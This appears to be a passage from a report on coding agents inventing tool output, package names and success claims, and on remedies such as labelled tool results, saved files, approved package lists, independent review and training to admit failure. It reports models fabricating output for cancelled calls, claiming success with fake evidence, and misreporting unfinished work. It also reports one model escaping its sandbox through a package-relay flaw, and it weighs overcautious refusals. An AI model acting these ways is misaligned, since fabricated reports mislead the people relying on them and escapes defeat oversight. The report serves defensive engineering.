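The harness controls what the model learns about each tool call, and an unclear result leaves room for a guess. Haiku 4.5 had received a reply with empty fields before it claimed to have created the hub. When Claude Code cancelled some of a group of tool calls, Opus 4.8 sometimes wrote the missing output itself. A harness can label such cases explicitly:

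| What happened | Unclear result | Clear result |
|---|---|---|
| A command succeeded and printed nothing | Blank | Finished without errors; no output |
| A search found nothing | Blank | Finished; 0 matches in 214 files |
| A file was too long | Its first and last 100 lines | Lines 101 to 900 omitted; request them by number |
| Another call failed first | Blank | Not run; cancelled because call 1 failed |

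These labels add only a few tokens each. No experiment has measured how many inventions they prevent, and a model can ignore a label, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the astropy session. A stricter harness can reject any edit to lines the model has not yet received.

Saving every finished artefact as a file prevents a different kind of invention. If the harness in the fox logo example had saved the drawing as `logo-v1.svg`, made the file read-only and kept its path in the summary, the model could have passed that path to a converter without having to reproduce the coordinates. Subagents should likewise receive the path of `settings.md`, not another model's description of it.

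*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends that the harness add each event in a session to a permanent log and store summaries separately, with links back to the log. If a summary overwrites the log, nobody can later restore what the summary left out. Jarmak also recommends giving every revised artefact a new identity, so that a passed test stays attached to the version it tested.

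In this design, an agent's own report can only mark work as ready for checking, and completion requires independent evidence. Jarmak illustrates the need for this with a model that submitted work in all of its trials but, according to an external check, solved only 44% of them. The book draws on 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners, and Jarmak notes that the strength of the evidence varies by topic. The storage scheme is sound engineering, but its effect on invention is unmeasured.

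### Limits on what an agent can install and how long it can try

Krentsel and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires and denying everything else by default. For packages, this means the harness installs only those on an approved list. An invented name then causes an error instead of a download, even if an attacker has registered it. The recommendation is based on established security practice, not on a measurement of coding sessions.

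A filter can have flaws. Krentsel and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model, during a test of its hacking skills, escaped its isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in the program that relayed its package requests. A filter that refuses a package also puts the agent in the situation that led other agents to fabricate dependencies. The error message should therefore state that the package needs approval and that the agent must not write a substitute.

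Another method restricts the model's output directly, by blocking any function call that is not on a list. Miranda-Pena and colleagues got mixed results, and the method increased the average time per answer from 22 to 35 seconds. It also requires control over how the model picks each token, which they had only with open models.

Limiting repeated repairs may reduce invented events. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined coding agents' transcripts and found fabricated success, meaning claimed results with fake evidence, in 26% of the failed runs. The fabrication came after the failure and did not cause it. Agents often kept working after they could no longer succeed, so the study recommends capping recovery effort. A harness could stop the agent after a set number of failed repairs and ask for a list of what it tried. The study did not test whether such a cap reduces fabrication, and the cap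 would also end some runs that were about to succeed.

### A final check with new evidence

A program should check the work first where it can, because a registry lookup or a comparison of two files doesn't depend on the model's account. A second model can look for problems that no program checks for, but it may make the same errors as the first.

Krentsel and colleagues explain that adding reviewers is not enough if they all receive the same requirements and context, because they then judge the work by the same assumptions without learning whether those assumptions are true. Suppose `settings.md` lists four settings, but the model in the example session reports three and writes a script that loads three. A reviewer that receives only the report and the script will find that they agree, but one that opens `settings.md` will notice the missing setting, even if it is the same model in a fresh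 session.

The results on self-checks fit this argument. When Spracklen and colleagues asked CodeLlama to check its package names from memory, it invented names at almost the same rate. Ashik and colleagues had models check their code against documentation in the prompt, and the share of programs that ran rose from 66% to about 74%. That increase includes a small gain from asking the models to reason before writing.

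Using a different model to review the code helps to some extent. In Spracklen and colleagues' study, most invented package names were each produced by only one model, so a second model would be unlikely to come up with the same name independently. But a reviewer sees the name in the code, and models often accept a well-formed fictional name they are given. The reviewer should therefore have access to the package registry and instructions to use it.

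Letting the second model make repairs requires similar caution. When Miranda-Pena and colleagues had o3-mini repair faulty programs, more of the programs ran. But in two of the three task collections, the repairs to code by the three larger models fixed inventions no more readily than other mistakes, so invented features made up roughly the same share of the remaining failures as before. In BigCodeBench, for example, the share for GPT-4 went from 36.6% to 35.4%.

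The reviewer should start in a fresh session, with the original request, the files and a way to run the code. It should see the first model's report only after reaching its own conclusions, because otherwise it may only look for evidence that the report is right. This means reading the material a second time, which takes little work for one script but a lot for a large project.

### Training models to admit failure

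Users can't retrain a commercial model, but its training affects how well an instruction to admit failure will work. Developers can reward such admissions directly, as OpenAI did with o3, although OpenAI's later models still misreported most of their incomplete file reviews. Developers also have to avoid producing a model that refuses questions it could have answered.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) measured this trade-off in agents that answer questions by searching for information. One experiment used reinforcement learning with different shares of unanswerable questions in the training data:

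| Unanswerable questions in training | Correct answers, out of all questions | Refusals | Precision (correct answers among those given) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.2% | 0.5% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 48.3% | 6.0% | 51.0% |
| 20% | 42.5% | 29.3% | 57.8% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 52.2% | 58.8% |

A small share improved both accuracy and precision slightly. With 30%, the model refused to answer more than half of the questions and gave about a third fewer correct answers, but its wrong answers fell from about 52% of all questions to 17%. Under the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, the cautious model would score higher than the one that nearly always answers if each wrong answer lost more than about half a point.

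The result also depended on the model's earlier training. When reinforcement learning started from a model already fine-tuned for the task, training with 20% unanswerable questions left the refusal rate below 1%. Because a fixed proportion of unanswerable questions did not reliably teach the models when to abstain, the paper proposes a reward that accounts for abstention. The experiments did not involve coding agents, where a refusal might concern one missing file in an otherwise possible task.

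Models may admit some failures without being rewarded for it, but later training can disturb this. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that models' reporting of failed attempts is unstable after reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome of the task. An instruction that worked with one version may therefore work less well with the next. A user can test this after each update with a few requests that mention a missing file.

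### Which remedies researchers have tested

The 2025 literature review by Gao and colleagues sorts remedies for invented code into five groups: supplying knowledge, changing the model or how it picks its words, prompting it to reason, editing its output, and having several agents cooperate. Most of the work they found was on retrieved documentation, further training and editing the output. Many studies of reasoning prompts measured code quality rather than how much was invented. Gao and colleagues also found few remedies designed specifically for code.

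Their groups omit most of the harness measures recommended here, such as labelled results, saved originals and approved package lists. These measures take little effort and address known causes, so they are worth adopting before anyone has measured their effect. The table rates the evidence for each remedy by how directly it concerns invention in coding work.

| Remedy | Kind of invention | Evidence | Main cost |
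|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions and short, relevant documentation | Names | Good: several experiments | Preparation; wrong pages can make results worse |
| Permission to report what is missing | Names, inputs, events | Moderate: one large test on needless edits, small tests on invention | Some needless refusals |
| Labelled tool results | Inputs, events | Weak: individual cases | Small changes to the harness |
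| Originals saved and passed by path | Inputs, converted products | Indirect: tests show what summaries lose | Storage |
| Approved packages only | Names | Argument from security practice | Delays; agents may write substitutes |
| A cap on repair attempts | Events | Weak: observed runs only | Some runs end too early |
| Final check with new evidence | All four kinds | Good for library errors, otherwise mostly argument | Extra model calls and time |
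| Training that rewards admitting failure | Inputs, events | Mixed, and partly from outside coding | Fewer correct answers if overdone |
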